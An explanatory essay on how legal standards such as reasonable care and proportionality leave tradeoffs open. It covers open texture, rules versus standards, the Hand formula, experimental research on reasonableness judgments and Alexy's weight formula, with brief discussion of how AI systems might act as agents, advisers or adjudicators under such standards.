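# How AI systems should handle tradeoffs that the law leaves open: reasonableness, proportionality and due care

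## What does the law leave open, and why does it do so on purpose?

Many legal duties depend on a general word such as "reasonable" or "proportionate". Drivers must take reasonable care, employers must provide a safe system of work, and police officers may use only proportionate force. Each duty involves a tradeoff between interests, such as other people's safety and the time or money a precaution takes, and the statute or judgment that creates the duty usually doesn't say how much weight to give each interest. Whoever has to act must decide at the time, and a court may later disagree. AI systems have begun to deal with these duties too, by driving cars, advising people on their legal obligations and, in experiments, judging whether someone's conduct was reasonable.

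To protect customers from spills, such as a dropped bottle of cooking oil, a legislature could require shops to inspect every aisle every fifteen minutes and to clear any spill within five minutes of finding it. Or it could require them to take reasonable care that customers do not fall. The fifteen-minute duty is a rule, a legal norm whose conditions the lawmaker fixes in advance, like a speed limit of 30 mph. The duty of reasonable care is a standard, a norm that needs an evaluative judgment each time someone applies it. In *How to Do Things with Standards*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly distinguishes rules, which use relatively precise, descriptive terms, from standards, which use terms that require thought or evaluation from the person who applies them.

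A manager can follow the five-minute rule by checking a clock, but under the standard has to consider how slippery the oil is, how busy the aisle is, and what else the one free employee is doing. The rule is easier to follow but sometimes gives the wrong result. Five minutes is too long to leave oil inside the main entrance on a Saturday, and needlessly strict for a few grains of rice in an aisle nobody is using.

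### Open texture

Even a rule can call for judgment. This is usually called "open texture", a term from the philosophy of language. Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 to argue against verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. He argued that nobody can complete the list of checks for a statement about the physical world. One of his examples is a substance that reacts chemically like gold but emits a new kind of radiation, which Bix (1991) discusses in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*. Existing usage does not settle whether to call it gold, and a definition that settled this case would leave other gaps. "Gold" is not vague in everyday use, but doubt about whether it applies is always possible. Waismann therefore described open texture as something like the "possibility of vagueness", a phrase central to Thornton's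 (2023) account in *Closing In on Open Texture*.

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into law to describe legal terms whose meaning leaves some cases unsettled, so that someone has to choose. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It first caused controversy in his 1958 debate with Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*, which is the subject of Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, an airplane or a pair of roller skates is one. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (1961), a chapter of Hart's book *The Concept of Law*, explains that these things share some features with the plain case and lack others, and that no settled usage decides between the reasons for and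 against applying the word. The person applying the rule must ask whether the new case is enough like the plain one in the respects that matter, which is in effect a choice.

Fuller denied that even the core of a rule's meaning was settled. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles does not seem meant to cover it. Fuller concluded that the words of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by themselves.

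English judges faced a real version of the problem in *Garner v Burr* (1951). Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind a tractor. It was an offense to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tires. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not think a coop was a vehicle. The appeal judges disagreed, because Parliament had wanted to protect roads and iron wheels damage them. *Law and Language*, Timothy Endicott's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how either result could have been lawful. One principle favors the purpose of the statute, and another favors clear limits on criminal liability. If the legal materials did not require either principle to prevail, the courts were free to move the law in either direction.

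Hart cited Waismann as his source for open texture, but Bix and Thornton both conclude that the two men were writing about different things. Waismann's doubts arise only in extreme hypothetical circumstances, whereas Hart's arise routinely in court. On Bix's reading, Hart based his case for judicial choice mainly on policy and much less on the nature of language. Judges could freeze the meaning of "vehicle" and apply it mechanically to everything with wheels. They would gain certainty, but they would be deciding "in the dark" cases that nobody had yet thought about. If Bix is right, and the passage in Hart supports him, the law is open partly by design, and a legal system can choose to be more or less open.

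Open texture is easily confused with ambiguity and plain vagueness. An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings, such as "duck" the bird and "duck" the movement, and context usually shows which one is meant. Plain vagueness is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of a "bald" tire. Rubber wears off a molecule at a time, and no single molecule makes the difference between a bald tire and one that isn't. Lawmakers can remove this kind of vagueness with a number, and for tires they typically do so by setting a minimum tread depth.

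Evaluative terms such as "reasonable" and "careless" are harder to replace with a number. They have borderline cases too, but applying them takes more than finding a point on a scale. A judge who asks whether a driver was careless has to form a view of the care that drivers owe to other people, and any line the judge draws follows from that view. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that such terms are vague at all. That seems too strong, since no theory of careless driving will identify the exact tread depth at which driving on worn tyres becomes careless. Still, these terms differ in kind from the park ban, which requires a choice at its edges. A duty of reasonable care requires evaluation in ordinary cases as well, though some are easy, such as that of a shop that fails to take reasonable care by leaving oil at its entrance all day.

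People who want to turn statutes into software have a practical reason to find these terms. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, use "open texture" broadly, for ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts such as justice, because all of them make law harder to program. They tested part of their account by asking 26 participants to mark the open-textured words in legal texts. Their agreement averaged 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So people can tell fairly reliably where a legal text calls for judgment, but this result doesn't show whether they would make the same judgment.

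### Why lawmakers choose standards

Hart argued that later choices are needed because every lawmaker has two handicaps, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles from the park were thinking of cars and buses, and they decided that quiet was worth excluding them. They had not thought of a child's electric toy car, so they had not decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. Better drafting would not have settled the question, because they had no answer to record. Someone has to decide the case when it arises, and that decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

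Due care in the law of negligence was Hart's main example of a standard that lawmakers adopt for this reason. The aim is for people to take precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much of other respectable interests. Stopping, looking and listening before a crossing is hardly a burden for a driver, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to a hospital. Nobody can list in advance all the interests that may conflict, so each person must weigh them, and a court can correct the result. Hart contrasted this with killing, where one consideration nearly always outweighs the rest and a rule with a few exceptions works well. He also described an intermediate technique. The legislature requires, say, a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and an agency that knows the industry turns the phrase into detailed rules before anyone is liable to a penalty.

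Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, makes an economic argument about the cost of deciding what a law requires. A rule and a standard may require the same conduct, he reasons, but they differ in when someone works out what that conduct is. With a rule, the lawmaker does this before anyone acts, and someone must study floors, falls and staffing levels to arrive at fifteen minutes. A standard is cheap to enact, but every shop that wants to comply must work out what reasonable care requires, or pay a lawyer to predict it, and every court must work it out again after an accident. The extra cost of a rule arises once, while the saving recurs each time someone uses it, so the choice depends mostly on how often the law will apply.

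A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Let a rule cost *R* to create and *r* each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost *S* to create and *s* to apply, where *R* is greater than *S* and *s* is greater than *r*. Over *n* applications the rule is the cheaper of the two when

*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

If a rule costs $1 million more to draft than a standard and saves $50 each time it is applied, it pays for itself after 20,000 applications. A rule about supermarket spills may well be applied that often, but one about a kind of accident that happens twice a century will not be, so a sensible legislature leaves such accidents to a standard.

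Kaplow adds that people who can find out cheaply what the law demands are more likely to act on it, so behavior tends to track rules more closely than standards that get their content only after people have acted. The dividing line can also shift over time, because a court decision that binds later courts acts partly as a rule. Cheap advice from AI would shift it too, by lowering *s* and so raising the number of applications at which a rule becomes worthwhile, unless the same systems made rules cheaper to write. One weakness of the comparison is that it treats information as something anyone can buy. If only the shop knows what extra inspections would cost, a standard, unlike a fixed interval, gives it a reason to exaggerate that cost.

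Endicott's defense of vague standards is largely about who should decide. A vague standard delegates power to a court or agency, which can serve the law's purpose if that body is better placed to judge than the legislature was. It can also encourage people to settle matters among themselves. A shop and its cleaning contractor, unsure what a court would call reasonable, have a reason to agree on their own schedule, and they know the building, though their agreement would not bind a customer who slips. A precise rule can be arbitrary. Under a five-minute limit, an employee who took six minutes because she was helping an injured child would break the rule, while one who spent four minutes finishing a phone call would not.

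Some philosophers value standards for their effect on the people who have to follow them. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that a word like "reasonable" can guide conduct, against the usual complaint that such words give little guidance and leave people unsure where they stand, contrary to the rule of law. His example is an Ohio statute, considered by the state's courts in *State v. Schaeffer* (1917), that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. On his account, the statute directed drivers to use their own practical reasoning to work out what speed suited the circumstances, which respects their capacity for agency as much as a rule does, in a different way. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Deliberation*, also sees value in getting citizens to deliberate, while granting that standards may make it harder to predict which conduct is permissible. This benefit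 depends on citizens doing the thinking themselves, so a driver who hands the question to a machine may lose it even if the machine chooses the right speed.

Open terms also make agreement possible. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people often settle a legal controversy by agreeing on a result and a modest reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. Legislators can do something similar with an abstract word. If one member wants safe shops at almost any price and another wants to protect small businesses, both can vote for "reasonable care", even though a debate over the number of minutes would have divided them. The disagreement then passes to the courts. Guitton and colleagues count this as one way open terms make legislation cheaper to produce.

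Some of these benefits may not come from vagueness. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that vagueness has no function in law and that its supposed benefits come from generality, meaning that a term covers many different cases. "Any liquid on the floor", for example, is very general but hardly vague. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, concedes that most arguments for the value of vagueness confuse it with generality, but holds that vagueness has its own uses, including delegation and reaching decisions with less effort. Sorensen's objection seems to have less force against evaluative terms, because a legislature that writes "reasonable care" delegates an evaluation, which a general phrase like "any liquid on the floor" would not do.

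### What openness costs

Lanius opens with *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the US Supreme Court required schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Many Southern school boards treated this vague phrase as permission to delay, which would have been harder if the order had set a date. Segregation continued in much of the region for another decade.

The main drawback for people who mean to comply is uncertainty. The shop may learn how often it should have inspected the aisle only from a judgment, after the customer has fallen. If the law was indeterminate at the time, the judge is holding the shop to a duty it did not determinately have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this looks to some like retroactive lawmaking. Dworkin would have rejected that description, because he thought there was virtually always a right answer about the parties' rights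 for the judge to find. But even if there was one, the manager had no reliable way of finding it beforehand.

Treatment can also be uneven. Two judges may look at the same puddle and inspection log and disagree, without either making a mistake that an appeal court would correct. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, describes a related objection to evaluative terms: people apply the standard to themselves first, officials and judges apply it to them later, and the two applications may disagree. Waldron concludes that such terms work best where there is good reason to expect the two to agree. A standard of reasonable care is safer among people who share roughly the same idea of carelessness than among people who do not.

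Delegated power can also become arbitrary. An officer who may stop anyone driving at an "unreasonable" speed has more room to act on prejudice than one who must rely on a radar gun. American courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids or invites arbitrary enforcement. Ogale (2022), in *Vagueness and Nondelegation*, connects this doctrine with the constitutional limits on Congress's power to delegate lawmaking, because a vague statute passes lawmaking authority to courts and the executive. Endicott's argument for delegation and this argument against it describe the same transfer of power, but they differ over whether the recipient will use it well and whether anyone can check.

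### The positions an AI system can occupy

An AI system may receive some of that power as an agent, an adviser or an adjudicator. An agent is a system whose conduct a court will measure against the standard, such as a self-driving car, or the software that directs a shop's cleaning robot and leaves the oil for ten minutes. An adviser informs someone else's decision, as when a manager asks it how often to inspect the aisles. An adjudicator judges conduct, as when an insurer uses it to decide whether the shop took reasonable care. The agent may have only seconds and an incomplete view of the facts. The adviser has to predict what adjudicators will say. The adjudicator has a full record, but hindsight can distort its judgment. One system used in ten thousand shops could also treat people more consistently than ten thousand managers would, while concentrating in its developer the discretion that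 the law had spread among those managers.

Many of the AI systems at issue are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text so that they can produce text. People now also use them for actions such as operating software or placing orders.

If Hart was right about indeterminate aims, an AI in any of these positions will meet cases for which the lawmaker had no answer. It could handle the tradeoff in three ways. Imitation means reproducing the judgments people make, or would make, under the standard. Referral means leaving the tradeoff to a person or institution with authority over it. Commensuration means putting the competing values on one scale to calculate the tradeoff. If there is oil on the floor, a system that imitates would do what careful shop managers do, and one that refers would call the manager. A system that commensurates would put a price on ten minutes of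 an employee's time and on a broken hip, multiply the price of the hip by the chance of a fall, and compare the two amounts.

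## How do people decide what reasonable care requires?

An AI system can imitate careful shop managers only if there is some pattern in what people count as careful. In American negligence cases, jurors usually decide what counts, and judges give them little guidance. Delaware's fairly typical standard instruction defines negligence as a lack of the care that "a reasonably prudent and careful person would exercise in similar circumstances". Jurors must work out whether such a person compares costs, follows common practice or thinks about what people owe one another. Legal scholars have developed a rival account of reasonable care from each of these ideas.

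Whichever account is right, the standard is objective. Courts compare the defendant with a generic careful person and do not ask whether the defendant tried hard. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) illustrates this with the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near his boundary and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had done his best, but the court held him liable. Courts do compare a seven-year-old with other children of that age, a doctor with other doctors and a blind person with other blind people, but they generally make no allowance for an adult's cognitive disability.

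### Cost against expected harm

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that sank off a pier in New York Harbor. The owner had left no attendant, or "bargee", on board, who could have called nearby boats for help and prevented much of the loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner was liable if *B* was less than *P* times *L*. The harbor was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges, so the court thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away.

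This is the Hand formula. Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, explains that its supporters normally apply it to one particular precaution that the defendant did not take. What counts is then the harm that this precaution would have prevented, which may be less than all the harm the activity threatened. If *p*₀ is the chance of harm without the precaution and *p*₁ the chance with it, the defendant owes the precaution when

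*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

Suppose a $10,000 guard rail around a machine would cut the chance of a $1 million injury from 2% to 0.5%. The rail would prevent $15,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so reasonable care requires the factory to install it. Adding a $5,000 sensor would cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, preventing only $1,000 of expected harm, so reasonable care does not require the sensor. Testing the two as a package would wrongly suggest that the factory owes both, because together they cost $15,000 and prevent $16,000 of expected harm. The package passes only because the rail's $5,000 net benefit exceeds the sensor's $4,000 net loss.

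Courts occasionally have figures like these. In *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* (1988), a company had lost money to forged checks. Its bank examined the signatures on only a small random sample of checks, and the company argued that the bank should have examined them all. That would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and stopped few if any extra forgeries. The court ruled for the bank.

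The result often depends on the dollar value given to an injury, which the formula does not supply. The factory must install the guard rail only if a crushed hand counts as a loss of more than about $667,000. Judge Hand conceded that his variables were often impossible to quantify.

The formula also doesn't settle whose losses count. Scholars disagree about whether *L* includes losses the defendant expects to suffer. If $400,000 of the $1 million is damage to the factory's own machine, leaving that out reduces the expected harm prevented to $9,000, and the factory no longer has to install the rail. They also disagree about whether *B* is the cost to the defendant alone or to everyone, which matters if the rail would slow down the business next door. On the usual economic view, who gains and who loses makes no difference, so a person need not spend $500 to spare someone else an expected loss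 of $499, or to spare 499 people an expected loss of $1 each.

The formula is more prominent in universities than in courtrooms. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, listed Hand's three variables in 2010 as the "primary factors" in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. But no state defines negligence by the formula, and judges almost never put it to a jury. Richard Posner, a judge and the leading economic analyst of tort law, argued that this is because lawyers seldom give juries the figures, so jurors have to make rough judgments about the same quantities. If he is right, jurors who do have the figures should apply the formula.

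### What people usually do

On a second account, reasonable care is the care that people in the defendant's position ordinarily take. Jury instructions often use the phrase "ordinary care", and American courts treat compliance with custom as evidence of reasonable care and departure from it as evidence of negligence. This account is easier for jurors to apply, because they have seen many people drive or sweep floors but have probably never estimated the chance of a fall.

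Judging care by average conduct is a problem when most people are careless. If the average driver checks a phone in slow traffic, that standard excuses every collision that results. Jaeger describes a stricter version, the "aspirational" reasonable person, who is as careful as the most careful people in the community. He sets the level at about the ninetieth percentile, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A pedestrian who slips on a banana peel that one person in four would have noticed is careful enough by the average standard but negligent by the aspirational one. British law's benchmark for self-driving cars, the "careful and competent" human driver, is also meant to be better than average.

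Hand dealt with careless customs in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Working radio receivers would have brought them weather warnings, but these were not yet in general use on tugs. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio cost little compared with a cargo of coal, so the decision fits the formula he set out fifteen years later in *Carroll Towing*, though he did not present it as a calculation.

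Some judges give custom less weight. English lawyers have traditionally called the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus route. In 2014 Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court said that evidence from actual passengers about how they would have behaved would be "beside the point". He treated the reasonable person as a legal fiction expressing a standard that no survey could establish.

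### What people owe one another

The main philosophical alternative to the economic account is based on Kant's principle that people are free and equal and that nobody may treat another merely as a means. On this view, someone who exposes others to a significant risk without their consent acts unreasonably, even if the benefits exceed the harm. For example, a factory might save money by leaving out a guard rail and so expose its workers to the risk of losing a hand.

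Ernest Weinrib, one of the account's chief defenders, thinks the cost of a precaution is irrelevant once the risk is significant. A 2% chance of a crushed hand is presumably significant, so the factory would have to install the rail whether it cost $10,000 or $50,000. Other defenders give cost a limited role. All of them need some way to tell significant risks from trivial ones, because almost anything a person does puts somebody at some risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and injured a passer-by, Lord Oaksey said that a careful person guards against risks that are "reasonably likely to happen" and not against every foreseeable one. This test helps with freak accidents, but it doesn't specify how likely a risk must be, and the account has no agreed threshold.

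Related theories focus on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two ordinary drivers expose each other to much the same danger, whereas a driver who races through a residential street puts others in far more danger than they put him in. The feminist legal scholar Leslie Bender proposed replacing reasonableness in tort law with an ethic of care and concern for other people's safety.

### What experiments have found

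Each camp has claimed that its account describes what jurors already do, and researchers have begun to test this. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked people about quantities such as how long a criminal defendant waits for trial or how long a shop lets customers return a product. Some participants estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and others said what was reasonable or legally reasonable. The reasonable figure tended to fall between the other two. For trial delays, people put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the legally reasonable delay at 10. For return periods, they put the average at 4 weeks, the ideal at 6 and the reasonable period at 5. The average and the ideal together predicted judgments of reasonableness better than either did alone.

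Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good. This reading is plausible and explains why neither a careless custom nor perfection seems like the right standard. But it doesn't give a formula for combining the two. The reasonable refund period was halfway between the average and the ideal, while the reasonable trial delay was much closer to the ideal. The studies also leave open what makes something ideal, so an economist and a Kantian could both accept the results.

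Jaeger's 2021 experiments compared how custom and cost affect people's judgments of reasonable care. In the first two, with 99 and 111 participants, each person acted as a juror in four cases. In one case, a company had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides, which would have prevented the plaintiff's burns. Participants read that either 10% or 90% of companies in its position would have bought them, and that the trucks would save society an expected $50,000 but cost an extra $25,000 or $75,000. Two smaller experiments, with 60 and 53 people, varied only the share of others who would have avoided the accident.

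Custom mattered in all four experiments. Across them, participants found the defendant negligent in 77.3% of cases when 90% of others would have acted more safely, and in 50.5% when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference (66.5% when it was, 63.3% when it was not). Custom did not fully explain the judgments either, since 42% of participants in the first experiment found the defendant negligent even when the precaution was both rare and too expensive to be worthwhile. The smaller experiments did not show whether people use an average or an aspirational standard, because findings of negligence rose fairly steadily with the share of people who would have done better.

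Jaeger revised part of this picture in 2025 with five experiments on 1,046 people. Participants saw exact values for *B*, *P* and *L* and learned nothing about custom. In one case, a farmer chose a cheap farming method that might cause a landslide and destroy a neighbor's barn. A safe method would have cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. On a scale from 1 to 8, the average negligence rating was 5.9 when the safe method was cheap and 4.3 when it was expensive, so people did respond to cost. But they also rated the farmer more negligent when the landslide was more likely, even where the formula gave the same answer at both probabilities. The barn's value had no effect on the ratings.

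Some of these verdicts are hard to reconcile with any weighing of costs. In one case, safety would have cost the farmer $100,000, and his choice created a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. Even so, 44% of participants called him negligent. In a similar case about a cricket club that had not put up a net, the cost of the net made no significant difference when the defendant was an organization rather than an individual. In the last experiment, participants read what a cost-benefit analysis recommended, and probability still influenced their judgments, so poor arithmetic does not explain the results.

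Jaeger suggests that cost mattered in 2025 but not in 2021 because information about custom may have masked its effect in the earlier studies. The size of the differences is a less likely reason, because one of the 2021 experiments shifted the balance between cost and benefit by a factor of 81 without any effect, while a hundredfold difference in cost had a clear effect in 2025. If Jaeger is right, jurors consider cost mainly when they do not know what other people do. But in both sets of studies, individuals read short cases online, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence, rarely get clear numbers, and have to persuade each other.

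Other research has found influences that none of the three accounts would predict. In experiments by Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel that Jaeger reviews, participants judged a farmer who sprayed his trees at some risk to his neighbors' trees. They were more lenient when he sprayed to avoid losing $5,000 worth of fruit than when he sprayed to gain $5,000 worth, a distinction the formula does not make. People also judge a precaution differently once they know that someone got hurt, although the legal test is what the defendant could have foreseen. Tobia (2026) surveys the research in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and concludes that it counts against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test, and favors an intermediate standard.

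### How far people agree

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, Germany, India and Lithuania. People's judgments showed a similar hybrid pattern across languages, legal systems and levels of legal expertise. This is evidence against the assumption, made by many legal theorists, that "reasonable" is simply a flexible word with no common core.

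People can judge reasonable care in the same way and still reach different answers in particular cases. If drivers usually leave a gap of one second in one country and two seconds in another, people in both might blend the average with the ideal but disagree about whether a driver was too close. This could also happen within a country, since someone whose neighbors all clear their icy steps by seven in the morning has a different idea of normal care from someone whose neighbors wait for a thaw.

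Spruill and Lewis (2023), in *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?*, draw on research in psychology, law and sociology to argue that people's social and structural circumstances shape what they judge reasonable, and that this affects decisions as serious as whether to indict someone. Their paper is a review and a theory, so it gives reasons to expect groups to differ but does not measure how often they would reach different verdicts in a negligence case. Some American judges already assume that groups would differ. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991) a federal appeals court assessed alleged sexual harassment from the perspective of a reasonable woman, and in 2004 the same court assessed a racially hostile workplace from the perspective of a reasonable member of the plaintiff's racial or ethnic group.

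People also disagree about whether to adjust the standard in this way. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026) studied which of a defendant's features people carry over to the reasonable person they imagine. They wrote 11 cases and listed 15 features of each defendant, covering demographics, personality and actions. In one case, a woman whose husband had a history of abusing her shot him during an assault. Her features included her age, red hair, timidity and failure to seek help earlier. One group of 150 people rated how normal, how controllable and how relevant to the outcome each feature was. Another group of 200 answered questions about the reasonable person.

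When participants in Wu and colleagues' research imagined a reasonable person, they mostly started from the defendant and changed very little. Those who picked out the features a reasonable person would share with the defendant chose 59% of them, while those who picked out the features that would differ chose only 6%, nearly all of them actions. People tended to keep normal features and change abnormal ones that were within the defendant's control, which roughly matches the law's allowance for blindness but not for carelessness. They agreed much less about standards tailored to a personal trait, such as "a reasonable woman" or "a reasonable timid person". Average support for standards based on demographic traits was 55 out of 100, but many answers were close to 0 or 100. Wu and colleagues do not yet know whether people disagree about the same traits or accept some traits and reject others.

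### Which human practice?

It is hard for an AI to copy human practice when people disagree, as they do in the truck case. Suppose reinforced trucks would cost $25,000 and save $50,000, but only 10% of companies would buy them. An economist would call a company that didn't buy them negligent, while someone who equates reasonable care with average conduct would not. Mock jurors split roughly evenly when safe conduct was that rare. Legal doctrine permits either verdict because jurors may consider both custom and cost, and no rule sets how much each should count.

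A system trained mainly on law-and-economics scholarship might therefore reproduce a method that few jurors use. When Jaeger piloted his first experiment on a small class of graduate students in law and economics, nearly all of them applied the Hand formula. Judges' opinions are also a skewed source, because judges write at length about cases that raise a point of law, while juries decide most questions of reasonable care and give no reasons.

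Asking people to explain their judgments would not reliably show what influenced them. In the landslide case, participants said that the cost of safety, the chance of a landslide and the value of the barn had influenced them about equally, but the value of the barn had made no difference to their verdicts. A model trained on their explanations would therefore give weight to the barn's value, unlike one trained on their verdicts.

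## What does a proportionality test weigh, and can the weighing be written as a formula?

Proportionality requires that the harm an act does to one interest not be excessive compared with what it gains for another. Courts apply it mostly to public bodies. If a legislature bans a product and so limits someone's constitutional right, for example, judges must decide whether the benefit justifies the limit. Unlike jurors in a negligence case, constitutional judges follow a set sequence of steps and publish their reasoning. The method developed in German law, and courts in many other countries have adopted it.

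### The four steps

The government must have a legitimate aim, such as protecting public health. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court may uphold a law based on an aim that the legislature did not state when it passed the law, as Engel (2024) points out in *Gewichtsformel* (German for "weight formula").

The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it helps further the aim. Germany once required people who wanted only a falconry license to pass a shooting exam. The court struck down the requirement because the exam did nothing to ensure that people practiced falconry properly. Laws seldom fail this step. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose account of proportionality is probably the most influential, explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that most laws promote their aim at least a little, which is enough to pass.

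Necessity is a stricter requirement. A measure fails it if another measure would work equally well and interfere less with the right. German regulators banned sweets made of puffed rice because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court held that a label would protect shoppers just as well, so the ban was unconstitutional.

Suitability and necessity rule out only needless restrictions. Dropping the shooting exam makes falconers better off and nobody worse off, and replacing the ban with a label does the same for makers of puffed-rice rabbits. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Whether one is available depends mainly on facts, such as whether shoppers read labels, although someone still has to judge which of two restrictions is heavier.

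Cases are hard when every alternative makes someone worse off. Suppose the label would protect only 95% of the shoppers whom the ban would protect. The ban is then more effective, so it passes the necessity step, and the judges have to decide whether protecting the other 5% is worth putting the manufacturers out of business. This last step, where the law leaves the tradeoff open, is called balancing, or proportionality in the strict or narrow sense. Under Alexy's "Law of Balancing", the greater the detriment to one principle, the greater must be the importance of satisfying the other. This rules out a severe restriction for a trivial benefit, but it gives no method for judging how severe the restriction is or how trivial the benefit is.

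### The weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses the comparison as an equation. Suppose a measure interferes with principle *i*, such as freedom of expression, in order to protect principle *j*, such as personal dignity. The weight of *i* against *j* in that case is

*W*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) / (*I*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ).

*I*ᵢ is the intensity of the interference with principle *i*. *I*ⱼ is the intensity with which principle *j* would suffer if the government dropped the measure, so the formula compares an actual loss with a hypothetical one. *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are the principles' abstract weights, meaning their importance apart from the facts of the case. The right to life, for instance, has more abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. When the two principles have the same abstract weight, as many constitutional principles do, these terms cancel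 out. *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ measure how reliable the factual assumptions are on each side.

Judges grade intensity and abstract weight as light, moderate or serious, which Alexy represents as 1, 2 and 4. Factual assumptions count as 1 if reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if not evidently false. If the result is greater than 1, principle *i* prevails and the measure is unconstitutional, while a result below 1 means the measure may stand. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate. The constitution then permits the measure but does not require it, so the legislature's choice stands.

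Alexy's simplest example is a German decision on health warnings for tobacco. The court regarded the duty to print warnings as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, and the health risks of smoking as serious. With equal abstract weights and reliable facts on both sides, the result is 1/4, so the duty to print warnings stands.

The second grade is open to question. By Alexy's definition, *I*ⱼ should be the loss to health from having no warnings, which must be smaller than the whole harm of smoking, since many smokers ignore warnings. The same issue arose with precautions under the Hand formula. Here the legislature could keep the warnings either way, because even a light loss to health would give 1/1, a stalemate.

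Changing the measure affects the result more. A total ban on tobacco would seriously interfere with the producers' freedom, so the result would be 4/4 = 1, and the legislature would be free to choose whether to ban it. If it is only plausible that a ban would improve health, because smokers might buy smuggled cigarettes, *R*ⱼ falls to ½, the result rises to 4/(4 × ½) = 2, and the ban is unconstitutional. A judge who thought health more important in the abstract could still uphold the ban. If health has an abstract weight of 4 and the freedom to pursue a profession has 2, the result is (4 × 2 × 1)/(4 × 4 × ½) = 1, and the legislature is again free to choose.

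Money and health risks are at least partly measurable, so Alexy adds a case about insults. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks, and the magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it might discourage the staff from working as they had before.

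The judges reached different conclusions about the two insults. "Born murderer" belonged to a running joke about people's names at birth, in which the magazine had also called the federal president a "born citizen". The judges thought it harmed the officer moderately at most, so damages for it were unconstitutional. They considered "cripple" humiliating and seriously harmful, and found no flaw in awarding damages for it. The table shows the results under Alexy's formula, assuming equal abstract weights and equal reliability, and how they change if one grade changes.

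| Insult and grading | Harm to free expression from the award | Harm to the officer without the award | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Born murderer", as the court graded it | serious (4) | moderate (2) | 2 | damages fail |
| "Born murderer", one grade higher | serious (4) | serious (4) | 1 | damages may stand |
| "Cripple", as the court graded it | serious (4) | serious (4) | 1 | damages may stand |
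| "Cripple", one grade lower | serious (4) | moderate (2) | 2 | damages fail |

Alexy concedes that people can dispute whether "born murderer" was only a moderate harm. The outcome of the case depends on the answer to that question, and the formula doesn't help answer it.

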